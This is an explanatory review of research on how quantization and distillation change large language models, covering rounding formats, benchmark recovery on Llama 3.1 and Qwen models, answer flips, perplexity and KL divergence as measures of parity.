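# Evidence on whether quantized and distilled language models match their originals

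## How quantization and distillation change a model, and what a parity claim means

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the model multiplies with its input. Developers usually release them in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per weight. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion weights, takes up 64.0 GB in BF16 and 19.2 GB in a 4-bit format, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The 4-bit version fits on hardware with too little memory for the BF16 version, and it often runs faster.

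Quantization is the technique behind that saving. It keeps the model but stores each of its numbers in fewer bits. Distillation instead trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Both kinds of copy tend to come with a parity claim, a statement that the copy performs the same, or nearly the same, as the original. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, call an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 models "effectively lossless", while Google DeepMind describes its quantized Gemma 4 models as having "minimal impact on quality". The strength of such a claim depends on what the copying did to the model and on what the claim's author counts as a match.

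### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest form of quantization takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, places evenly spaced levels between them and moves every weight to the nearest level. With b bits there are 2^b levels. The gap between neighbouring levels is the step size, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, write as

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

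The file then stores a code for each weight, which is (weight − min) / s rounded to the nearest integer. To use the weight, the software computes min + s × code.

For example, the five invented weights −0.62, −0.15, 0.04, 0.31 and 0.88 span a range of 1.50. The step between adjacent quantized values is 1.50 / 255, or about 0.0059, at 8 bits and 1.50 / 15, or 0.1, at 4 bits.

| Weight | 8-bit code | 8-bit value | Error | 4-bit code | 4-bit value | Error |
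|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0 | −0.6200 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 |
| −0.15 | 80 | −0.1494 | +0.0006 | 5 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 112 | 0.0388 | −0.0012 | 7 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.31 | 158 | 0.3094 | −0.0006 | 9 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 0.88 | 255 | 0.8800 | 0 | 15 | 0.88 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is about 0.003 at 8 bits and 0.05 at 4 bits, or 17 times as much. Small weights change the most relative to their size, and the weight of 0.04 has doubled at 4 bits.

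One unusually large weight makes rounding error much worse. If 5.38 replaces 0.88, the 4-bit step grows to 0.4, and 0.04 and 0.31 now both round to 0.18. Quantizers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights, often 32, 64 or 128, its own step size, but the extra step sizes take up space. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) built and measured models in a nominally 4-bit format, which took 4.50 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5.00 with groups of 32. Two "4-bit" copies of one model can therefore differ in size and in rounding error.

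### The methods and formats in use

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. But a layer multiplies its inputs by thousands of weights and adds up the products, so the error in the sum is what matters. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, try to reduce that error.

In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues round a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to cancel the rounding error. They aim to keep the layer's output close to the original's on calibration data, a small sample of text that they run through the model. An individual weight may well end up further from its original value than it would with plain rounding.

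*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that between 0.1% and 1% of weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that large activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text) identify them better than large weights do. The method multiplies those channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but shrinks the relative rounding error. In an early test with 3-bit weights on OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, doubling the top 1% of channels cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the unrounded model.

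The other names that recur in the literature belong to number formats, which fix the levels that a rounded value may take.

- **NF4** has sixteen unevenly spaced levels. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, placed them to suit the bell-shaped distribution of trained weights, with one scale per block of 64, and they convert the weights back to BF16 for the arithmetic.
- **FP8** is an 8-bit floating-point format, so its steps are fine near zero and coarse among large values. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, define two variants and recommend E4M3 (four exponent bits, three fraction bits, largest value 448) for weights and activations.
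- **MXFP4 and NVFP4** are 4-bit floating-point formats whose values have a size of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, times a shared scale. In MXFP4, as Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two, for an average of 4.25 bits per number; in NVFP4, 16 numbers share a more precise scale, for 4.5 bits.
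- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and its levels have names such as Q4_0, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The digit gives the nominal bits. Q4_0 and Q8_0 round blocks of 32 weights with one scale each, while a K marks a newer scheme that divides blocks of 256 into smaller groups with scales of their own, and a final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large.

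Even a full GGUF name doesn't fix the number of bits per weight. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives about 4.5 for Q4_K_M, whereas Kaya reports 5.00 for builds of three small models. These schemes leave some parts of a model at higher precision, and those parts probably make up a larger share of a small model, which may explain some of the gap.

### Which numbers get rounded, and when

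Quantization can round weights, activations or the key-value cache, which stores attention data for text the model has already read. In researchers' shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and KV4 means a 4-bit cache.

Rounding only the weights shrinks the file and the amount of data the chip must fetch for each word, but the multiplication still runs at 16 bits. Rounding the activations as well lets the hardware multiply in low precision, but this is harder to do well. Kurtić and colleagues note that some activations are up to 100 times larger than the average, which is the same problem as the stray 5.38 on a larger scale. They also test integer and FP8 versions of W8A8, and the two score differently, so the label "W8A8" alone does not identify a format.

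The precision of the cache is also chosen separately. The cache grows with the length of the input, and Google DeepMind lists its memory use apart from that of the weights. For the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, an 8-bit cache adds 1.10 GB at 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a copy is described as "4-bit", that usually refers to the weights, and the cache may be at any precision.

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without further training. Frantar and colleagues needed about four GPU hours to do this for a model with 175 billion weights. Quantization-aware training continues to train the model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. Google used this method for Gemma 3, typically for 5,000 steps, with the unquantized model's probabilities as the target, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 4 also has quantization-aware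 versions, in Q4_0 and in a mobile format that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. If a model quantized this way behaves differently from its original, the cause could be either the rounding or the extra training.

### Distillation

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The probabilities hold more information than the pick. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of an image classifier shown a BMW. It gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot", and the ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things are alike. They therefore trained a small network to reproduce a large one's probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained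 in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74.

The same idea carries over to text, one token at a time. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models to minimise

−Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

where P_T is the teacher's probability for token x in a given context, P_S is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The quantity is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A student seldom gets there: Hinton and colleagues remark that a small model typically cannot match its targets exactly.

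Distillation can also use only the text the teacher generates. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large translation model translate the training sentences, then trained a smaller model on those translations as if they were correct. This discards most of the teacher's distribution. In their German–English experiments, the translation used to train the student had, on average, 1.3% of the teacher's probability across all possible translations. The students still did well, and one roughly equalled its teacher's translation score.

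Many current teachers can be distilled only from their written output. Distillation on probabilities needs access to the teacher's internals, so *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls it impractical for closed models such as GPT-5. Developers sometimes use written outputs even when the teacher is open. For example, DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by training Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 800,000 selected samples from its much larger R1.

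Each weight in a quantized model approximates a weight in the original. A distilled model, or student, has its own weights, usually fewer than its teacher's, and often its own earlier training. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is a Qwen model that was further trained on R1's answers. So there is less reason to expect a student to resemble its teacher on anything the distillation samples did not cover.

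Some copies are both quantized and distilled. *Quantize the Target, Quantize the Drafter* (2026) distills the BF16 version of Qwen3.5-4B into a 4-bit AWQ copy of the same model, and this training moves the copy's probabilities back towards the original's. Other studies quantize models that are already distilled, as Liu and colleagues do with the R1-Distill family. They compare each quantized model with its BF16 version, so a small loss does not show how close the distilled model is to R1.

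### Three meanings of "match"

Most parity claims rest on average scores. Developers run both models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and compare the percentages answered correctly. They often report the comparison as recovery, the copy's score divided by the original's. A stricter standard requires the copy to give the same answer as the original on each question. Suppose both models get 800 of 1,000 questions right, but the copy fails 50 that the original passed and passes 50 that the original failed. Recovery is 100%, even though the outcome changed on 100 questions.

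The strictest standard compares the two models' output probabilities, usually by KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the probabilities are identical everywhere and the software picks tokens by the same rule, the answers and scores must also be identical. But two models can give the same answers and get the same scores even when their probabilities differ.

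Kaya's measurements show that an 8-bit copy can match its original by one standard and differ by another. The study compared 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their originals on harmful requests, after filling in the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The likelihood that the copies gave to a set of reference replies differed from the originals' by at most 0.002 nats (natural-log units) per token. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals' word for word, and an AI judge's verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall compliance rate shifted by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

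Kaya attributes this to the software choosing the most probable token at each step. A tiny change in the probabilities could swap one early token, and the text after it would then differ. By contrast, when Kaya reran two of the original models, each reproduced its text exactly in all 100 trials. Many replies in this test were near the boundary between refusing and complying, so verdicts on ordinary questions may be steadier.

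Training can also produce a copy that meets one standard but not another. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares ordinary quantization-aware training, which trains the copy to predict the correct next token, with training it to match the original's probabilities. The two methods reach a similar loss, but only the second brings the KL divergence between copy and original close to zero. A copy from ordinary quantization-aware training can therefore predict text about as well as the original while assigning measurably different probabilities.

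All three standards compare a model with an original, but some models are released only in low precision, and for those the low-precision version is the original. Micikevicius and colleagues point out that a model trained in FP8 can run in FP8 without conversion. *Four Over Six* (2025) lists a natively quantized model as one of the expected benefits of training in 4-bit formats, though it describes such training as still difficult. Expanding a low-precision model's numbers to 16 bits does not restore any lost detail, and agreement between the two versions shows only that the conversion worked.

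## Average scores on standard benchmarks

The best evidence for near-lossless compression comes from benchmark averages on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024. Kurtić and colleagues quantized the instruction-tuned versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights (8B, 70B and 405B) to three formats and ran more than 500,000 evaluations.

### Llama 3.1 at 8 and 4 bits

The FP8 and INT8 copies are the floating-point and integer versions of W8A8. FP8 needs only plain rounding and no calibration data. For INT8, GPTQ rounds the weights, and at the 70B size SmoothQuant also shifts some of the difficulty of rounding activations onto the weights. The INT4 copies are W4A16, and GPTQ rounds their weights to integers in groups of 128.

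The academic tests come from two public collections. Open LLM Leaderboard V1 covers school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. V2 is harder, with graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, multi-step puzzles and instruction following, and it rescales scores so that random guessing gets zero. The table gives the recovery of each average score, in percent.

| Format | 8B, V1 | 8B, V2 | 70B, V1 | 70B, V2 | 405B, V1 | 405B, V2 |
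|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (W8A8) | 99.3 | 101.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 | 99.9 |
| INT8 (W8A8) | 100.3 | 101.5 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| INT4 (W4A16) | 98.7 | 96.1 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

FP8's average recovery never falls below 99.3%, and its lowest recovery on any individual task where the original scores above 40 is 98.4%. On Arena-Hard, a more open-ended test in which an AI judge rates answers to 500 chat prompts, the confidence intervals of all formats overlap with the original's. The 8-bit copies recover 99.9% on two coding tests and the 4-bit copies 98.9%, and every format recovers at least 98% on a long-input test. The study also covers six R1-Distill reasoning models, on which FP8 recovers 99.0% to 101.0%. INT4 recovers 97.2% to 99.5% on five of them and 93.5% on the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

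INT4 looks better on V1 than on V2, but V2 is the fairer test because the researchers tuned their quantization settings on V1 and used V2 to check them. All five researchers work at Red Hat AI, part of a software company that distributes quantized models and so benefits from a favourable result. However, they publish scores for every task, so readers can check the individual results as well as the averages.

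The results of Kurtić and colleagues also depend on careful tuning. An earlier evaluation by Jemin Lee and colleagues found that the 405B model scored about 10 points lower on V2 in INT8 than in FP8. Kurtić's team cut that gap to 0.7 points with better settings.

Academic tests can also miss losses that appear on other tasks. When the same team compared GPTQ with AWQ at 4 bits on the 8B model, GPTQ recovered 98.0% of the original's score on academic tests and AWQ recovered 98.4%. On chat and coding, GPTQ recovered 97% and AWQ only 92%.

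Wording changed far more than scores did. The team compared answers to the chat prompts, with the software always choosing the most probable token. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the 8B model. Measures of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.9.

### How small a drop counts as none

Kurtić and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for "effectively lossless", and cut-offs vary among the papers that do set one. Liu and colleagues call a drop of at most 1% lossless, so they recommend W8A8 and W4A16 for reasoning models. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) treats drops of up to 2 points as negligible and those under 4 points as "negligible-to-moderate". Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call a copy "task-lossless" if its mean recovery is at least 99%.

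Whether a copy counts as matching its original can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. The 8B model's score on V2 falls from 27.6 to 26.5 in INT4. This 1.1-point loss is within a 2-point limit, but the copy recovers 96.1% of the original score and so would fail a rule requiring 99%. A fixed limit in points allows a larger percentage loss when the original's score is lower.

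Helcig and colleagues argue that a copy scoring within about 1% of the original is lossless for practical purposes. Developers usually recommend running open models with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and under those settings even an unquantized model's scores vary by about 1% from run to run. The threshold is a sensible guide to what a user might notice in a single run. It is weaker as a definition of equality, because a steady 1% loss would remain after random variation averaged out over many runs.

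The number of bits a copy needs also depends on the standard it must meet. Helcig and colleagues use a method that gives different layers different precision, and they reach task-lossless copies at as few as 3.3 bits per weight, and at 3.59 for Llama-3.3-70B. Keeping the next-token probabilities nearly identical as well, with an average overlap of 99%, takes 5 to 6 bits. They also class ordinary 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ as lossy, citing the Llama 3.1 study for drops of 3–5% on some complex tasks. Two of them co-wrote that study, whose abstract describes INT4 as "rivaling 8-bit quantization". Both descriptions fit the data, because the abstract is describing averages and the 3–5% drops are on the worst tasks.

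A threshold is most convincing when someone sets it before seeing the scores. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this in MLPerf, its benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software. Entries that run Llama 3.1 405B in its closed division must reach 99% of the accuracy of a 16-bit reference. When MLCommons added the older Llama 2 70B, it explained that submitters trade accuracy for speed, so their output should stay close to that of a 32-bit reference model. Parity claims seldom come with a threshold set in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and found none with a numerical margin declared beforehand.

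### How an average hides a local loss

An average score can hide a large loss on one task. If a model scores 80 on each of 20 equally weighted tasks, and its copy matches it on 19 but scores 40 on the last, the copy's average is 78, or 97.5% of the original's. Even if the copy had to keep 99% of the original's average, its score on one task could fall from 80 to 64. Adding more tasks on which the copy does well would make the drop in the average even smaller.

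An average can also hide a loss on one task behind gains on others, and some of those gains are due to chance. The FP8 copy of the 8B Llama model scores 101.2% of the original's average on V2. The whole gain comes from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where the copy scores 5.7 and the original 3.7 on a scale that sets guessing at zero. On the other five tasks combined, the two models score the same.

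Recovery can be calculated in two ways, and the results can differ sharply. Kurtić and colleagues average the scores first, then divide the compressed model's average by the original's. Dividing task by task and averaging the ratios would raise their 101.2% to 109.9%, because the two-point gain on GPQA counts as a recovery of 156%. The second method weights every task's ratio equally, but it magnifies noise wherever the original scores near zero.

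A single average can hide differences between groups of tasks, and reporting each group separately is a partial remedy. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* does this for newer models, including Qwen3, and finds that accuracy usually changes little on general tasks but falls more on reasoning tasks under the same quantization settings. For Qwen3-30B in INT4, most reasoning drops are under 4 points, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B loses a lot of accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition.

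### Which abilities hold and which go first

Compressed models tend to keep their accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and well-known facts, and to lose it first on long calculations, rare facts and answers that require a rigid format. The evidence for this pattern is stronger for heavy compression than for well-made 4-bit and 8-bit copies.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared quantization and distillation with pruning, which deletes weights. It used more than 40 datasets and 13 metrics: four for performance, six for reliability (such as safety and privacy) and three for efficiency. The main tests covered two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The distilled students began as cut-down or compressed versions of their teachers, so the results do not cover students that were trained separately before distillation, such as R1-Distill.

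The table shows the percentage of the original's performance that each copy kept, calculated for each task and then averaged. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Copy | Knowledge | Reasoning | Languages and bias | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AWQ (W4A16) | 99.8 | 87.4 (77.0–97.8) | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama, GPTQ (W4A16) | 99.9 | 81.2 (71.4–91.0) | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Llama, SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 97.2 | 87.6 (77.3–97.8) | 81.9 | 96.5 |
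| Llama, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95.1 | 61.4 (52.6–70.1) | 65.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 | 40.2 (32.1–48.2) | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen, AWQ (W4A16) | 99.0 | 95.4 (86.2–104.6) | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, GPTQ (W4A16) | 99.1 | 99.1 (89.3–108.9) | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| Qwen, SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 99.5 | 97.5 (88.0–106.9) | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 57.3 (49.1–65.5) | 94.1 | 91.1 |

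Reasoning scores are well below knowledge scores in the pruned and distilled copies. The quantized Llama copies also show a clear gap, but the reasoning intervals for the quantized Qwen copies all include 100. The evidence that quantization harms instruction following is weak, because it comes from 300 questions and the interval for Llama under GPTQ runs from 65.7 to 113.1. The distilled Llama copy's loss in instruction following is too large to attribute to the small number of questions.

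The Llama results also conflict with those of Kurtić and colleagues. Both groups used GPTQ to quantize the 8B model to 4 bits (W4A16) and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kurtić and colleagues' copy scored 82.9 against the original's 82.8, a recovery of 100%, while von Rad and colleagues' copy scored 71.6 against 76.8, a recovery of 93%. Kurtić and colleagues had tuned the rounding and chosen the calibration data with care, whereas von Rad and colleagues used default settings. The two groups also prompted the models differently, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

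Quantization usually lowers the scores of small models the most. In the same study, Qwen3-0.6B, from 2025, kept 83% of its GSM8K score under GPTQ and 73% under AWQ, while Qwen3-8B kept 97% or more under both. Qwen3-32B was an exception, losing 22% under AWQ. However, its unquantized version scored only 71.7, well below the 4B model's 84.5, which suggests a problem in how the study tested the 32B model.

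Retained performance also predicted some kinds of reliability poorly. Across 17 combinations of model and method, its rank correlation was 0.90 with ethics scores and 0.86 with robustness, but only 0.36 with fairness, 0.33 with privacy and −0.04 with safety.

Part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning results comes from scoring. Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, but almost none of those that require writing out a number. One heavily pruned Llama copy in the study scored 27.6 on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which the original scored 61.4. The copy kept 45% of the original's score but only 7% of its lead over guessing. Corrected for guessing, the Wanda copy in the table keeps 43% on MMLU instead of 66%, much closer to its 25% on GSM8K. The same correction reverses the order for the SmoothQuant copy of Llama, which keeps 93% on MMLU and 95% on GSM8K. The gap remains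 for the 4-bit GPTQ copy because its MMLU score hardly moved.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, included this correction in their measurements. They took eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, mostly from 2024, and damaged each in seven ways. Four were random (adding noise to the weights, setting some to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers), and the other three were GPTQ and two pruning methods. Each model then answered 16 short tasks in four formats: choosing among options, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a small JSON template, and writing it twice.

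Their model of the damage has one number for its strength, h, and one for each task's fragility, n:

(a − k) / (a₀ − k) ≈ exp(−n × h)

Here a is the damaged model's accuracy, a₀ is the original's, and k is the accuracy of guessing. With h at 0.2, the damaged model keeps 90% of the original's lead over guessing on a task with n = 0.5 and 67% on a task with n = 2. More damage lowers both percentages but never changes which is higher.

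The order proved similar whatever the damage. Within a model, task fragility under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and fragility under compression correlated with fragility under random damage at 0.875. Three properties predicted it:

- **Security of the answer.** Tasks failed earlier when the original gave the correct answer only a small lead in probability over the best wrong one. A further analysis suggests that halving this lead, measured in log-probability, makes a task about four times as fragile. Capitals of well-known countries had large leads and lasted longest, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. Each extra number in an addition made it more fragile.
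- **Familiarity of the fact.** Among facts the original knew, those whose answers were rare in a large public text collection disappeared first.
- **Format of the answer.** Under compression, writing a bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing from options, the JSON template 2.1 times and writing the answer twice 6.5 times. When the last of these went wrong at intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke the template, and most of those still contained the correct answer.

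These properties explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether knowledge is robust, because "knowledge" can mean picking a famous capital from a list or recalling an obscure term unaided. Wang and Bagci rechecked 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for guessing or compared only tasks with the same format. Liu and colleagues' finding that quantization does more damage on harder mathematics problems still held, since all their problems had the same format.

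The shared order barely held between models quantized with GPTQ (median correlation 0.095 over six pairs), though each model's order still followed its own order under random damage. Tasks with long answers did not reliably fit the shared order either. In a test with noise and pruning, GSM8K with written-out reasoning became more fragile under pruning in three of four models, while IFEval, an instruction-following test, stayed among the more robust tasks throughout.

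Most of the copies in the study were also far more damaged than what developers would call near-lossless, with GPTQ settings as low as 2 bits. Among copies that kept at least 85% of their ability, fragility still predicted which tasks lost most, but less well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. For a good 4-bit copy, the fragility ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which tasks to test first, but the tasks still need to be tested.

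## Individual answers that change while the average holds

Many answers can change on a task even when its score barely moves. In a variation on the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a copy gets wrong 50 of the 800 questions the original got right, but gets right 48 of the 200 the original got wrong. The score falls by only 0.2 points, to 79.8%, although 98 answers, or 9.8%, changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Researchers call each such change a flip.

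The change in accuracy depends on the difference between gains and losses, while the flip rate depends on their sum. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, calls them "helps" and "hurts" and gives the relation for a test with N questions:

change in accuracy = (helps − hurts) / N

The share of answers that flip is (helps + hurts) / N. In the example, the change in accuracy is −2 / 1,000 and the share of flips is 98 / 1,000.

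### Flips in compressed models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They used six ways of quantizing Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights, and compared the results with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The table shows that case and some others, including two from further tests. Bitsandbytes is a widely used quantization library, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

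| Copy | Test | Accuracy change (points) | Flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat, SmoothQuant W8A8 | MMLU | −2.36 | 13.62 |
| Llama-2-13B chat, GPTQ W4A16 | MMLU | −0.14 | 6.49 |
| Llama-2-70B chat, GPTQ W8A16 | MMLU | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B chat, bitsandbytes 4-bit | PIQA | 0.00 | 6.09 |
| Command R+, bitsandbytes 8-bit | GSM8K | 0.00 | 12.43 |

The 8-bit copy of Command R+ kept exactly the same score on school mathematics, even though one answer in eight flipped. It is a better example of a hidden change than the copy with the most flips, which also lost accuracy. By contrast, quantizing to 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations changed almost no MMLU answers.

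These counts leave out questions where the copy replaces one wrong answer with another. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20–40%, according to Dutta and colleagues. *HiFA4* includes them, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

The pattern persists in newer models. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that a training process or a user can pick the better one. A 4-bit NF4 copy of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.03 points on a standard test of 2,985 pairs of answers, but 4.0% of its choices changed. Across six models and four 4-bit quantization methods, between 1.1% and 12.3% of choices changed.

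Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both models get right. In the opening example it is 75.0%. The two accuracy scores only set limits on it: it cannot exceed the lower score or fall below their sum minus 100%, so here it could lie anywhere from 59.8% to 79.8%. Once it is known, the flip rate follows:

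flip rate = original's accuracy + copy's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

For the example, this gives 80.0 + 79.8 − 150.0, or 9.8%.

Rababah and colleagues overstate one flip rate. On ARC, a school science test, Mistral-7B and its 6-bit copy had a correctness agreement of 68.2%, meaning both answered that share of the questions correctly. The paper concludes that the other 31.8% flipped, but that figure includes questions both models got wrong. The models' accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so the flip rate, the share of questions that exactly one model got right, was 15.4%.

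The study behind the 15.4% figure may well have tested the originals and the copies under different settings. Its 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.2% on ARC and the original 81.1%, a far larger drop than other researchers find at 8 bits, while its 8-bit copy of Vicuna-7B beats the original by more than 10 points. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, the published figures imply that 45% of answers flipped in a 6-bit copy of Vicuna, while Dutta and colleagues found 3–11% for 4-bit copies of their models. Correctness agreement is still a sound measure, but the study's values are weak evidence of how much quantization changes a model's answers.

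### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Losses and gains are about equal, even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a changed wrong answer can land on another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, which can swap two options that are nearly level but seldom two that are far apart. Models tend to have narrower margins when they are wrong. For Llama-2-70B chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 on right answers and 0.434 on wrong ones.

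Before quantization, that model got about 632 of every 1,000 questions right and 368 wrong. Its 4-bit GPTQ copy changed 3.7% of the right answers, or about 24, and 9.5% of the wrong ones, or about 35. The published accuracy and flip rate imply that about 19 of those 35 became correct. That is more than half, whereas switching at random to one of the other three options would give the correct answer a third of the time. The correct option was probably often the original model's close second choice. The net loss was about 5 correct answers per 1,000 questions.

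Shewale and colleagues turn the margin into a probability. A reward model gives each of two answers a score, and the margin m is the difference. If rounding adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to that difference, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with almost no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of σ about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ about 2% of the time. In the measurements, 89–100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings with ordinary reward models, typically by 20–45%, and it failed for some language models used as judges, so it is best taken as an approximation.

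Small margins also help explain why smaller models change more of their answers. Under NF4 quantization, a 0.6-billion-weight reward model had margins below 2σ on 24.9% of its choices, compared with 7.0% for an 8-billion-weight model from the same family.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the original was less confident, in this case a decision model, Clef-flash. Questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for 86–100% of the flips, depending on the format. The 4-bit NVFP4 copy still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

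Gains and losses don't have to balance, though. In all 24 combinations of model and method that Shewale and colleagues list, harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones. The closest split was 60 to 59, but for the smallest model under plain 4-bit rounding it was 258 to 110, and accuracy fell by 5 points. The original models were 88–95% accurate, so they had few wrong answers that could become right by chance.

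### What perplexity can miss

Opposite changes can also cancel in perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual tokens of a text. Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both products are 0.16 and both perplexities are 2.5, although the copy is much worse than the original at predicting the first token and much better at predicting the second.

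Dutta and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B chat. As the noise increased, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens in a test text that the model would have picked fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. Symmetric noise leaves the average log-probability unchanged by construction. The researchers offer it only as an analogy for quantization, but they found that real quantization also changed token log-probabilities roughly symmetrically around zero.

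A compressed model can lose rare knowledge while its average score holds. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether eight small models in GGUF formats, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, could still define rare words. Perplexity clearly distinguished the unusable copies, but it could not show the level of compression at which a model lost the words' meanings.

### Measuring the distance from the original

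KL divergence avoids the cancellation. For one position in a text it is

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the original's probability for token x, Q(x) is the copy's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a change at one token can't offset a change at another. Over the copies that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, KL divergence and flips had a rank correlation of 0.981. Either measure would have put those copies in nearly the same order.

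The size of a KL figure is harder to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their most probable next tokens differed. Many of these differences, called token flips, would never change a final answer. The flip rate closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.04 means roughly 4% of tokens flip.

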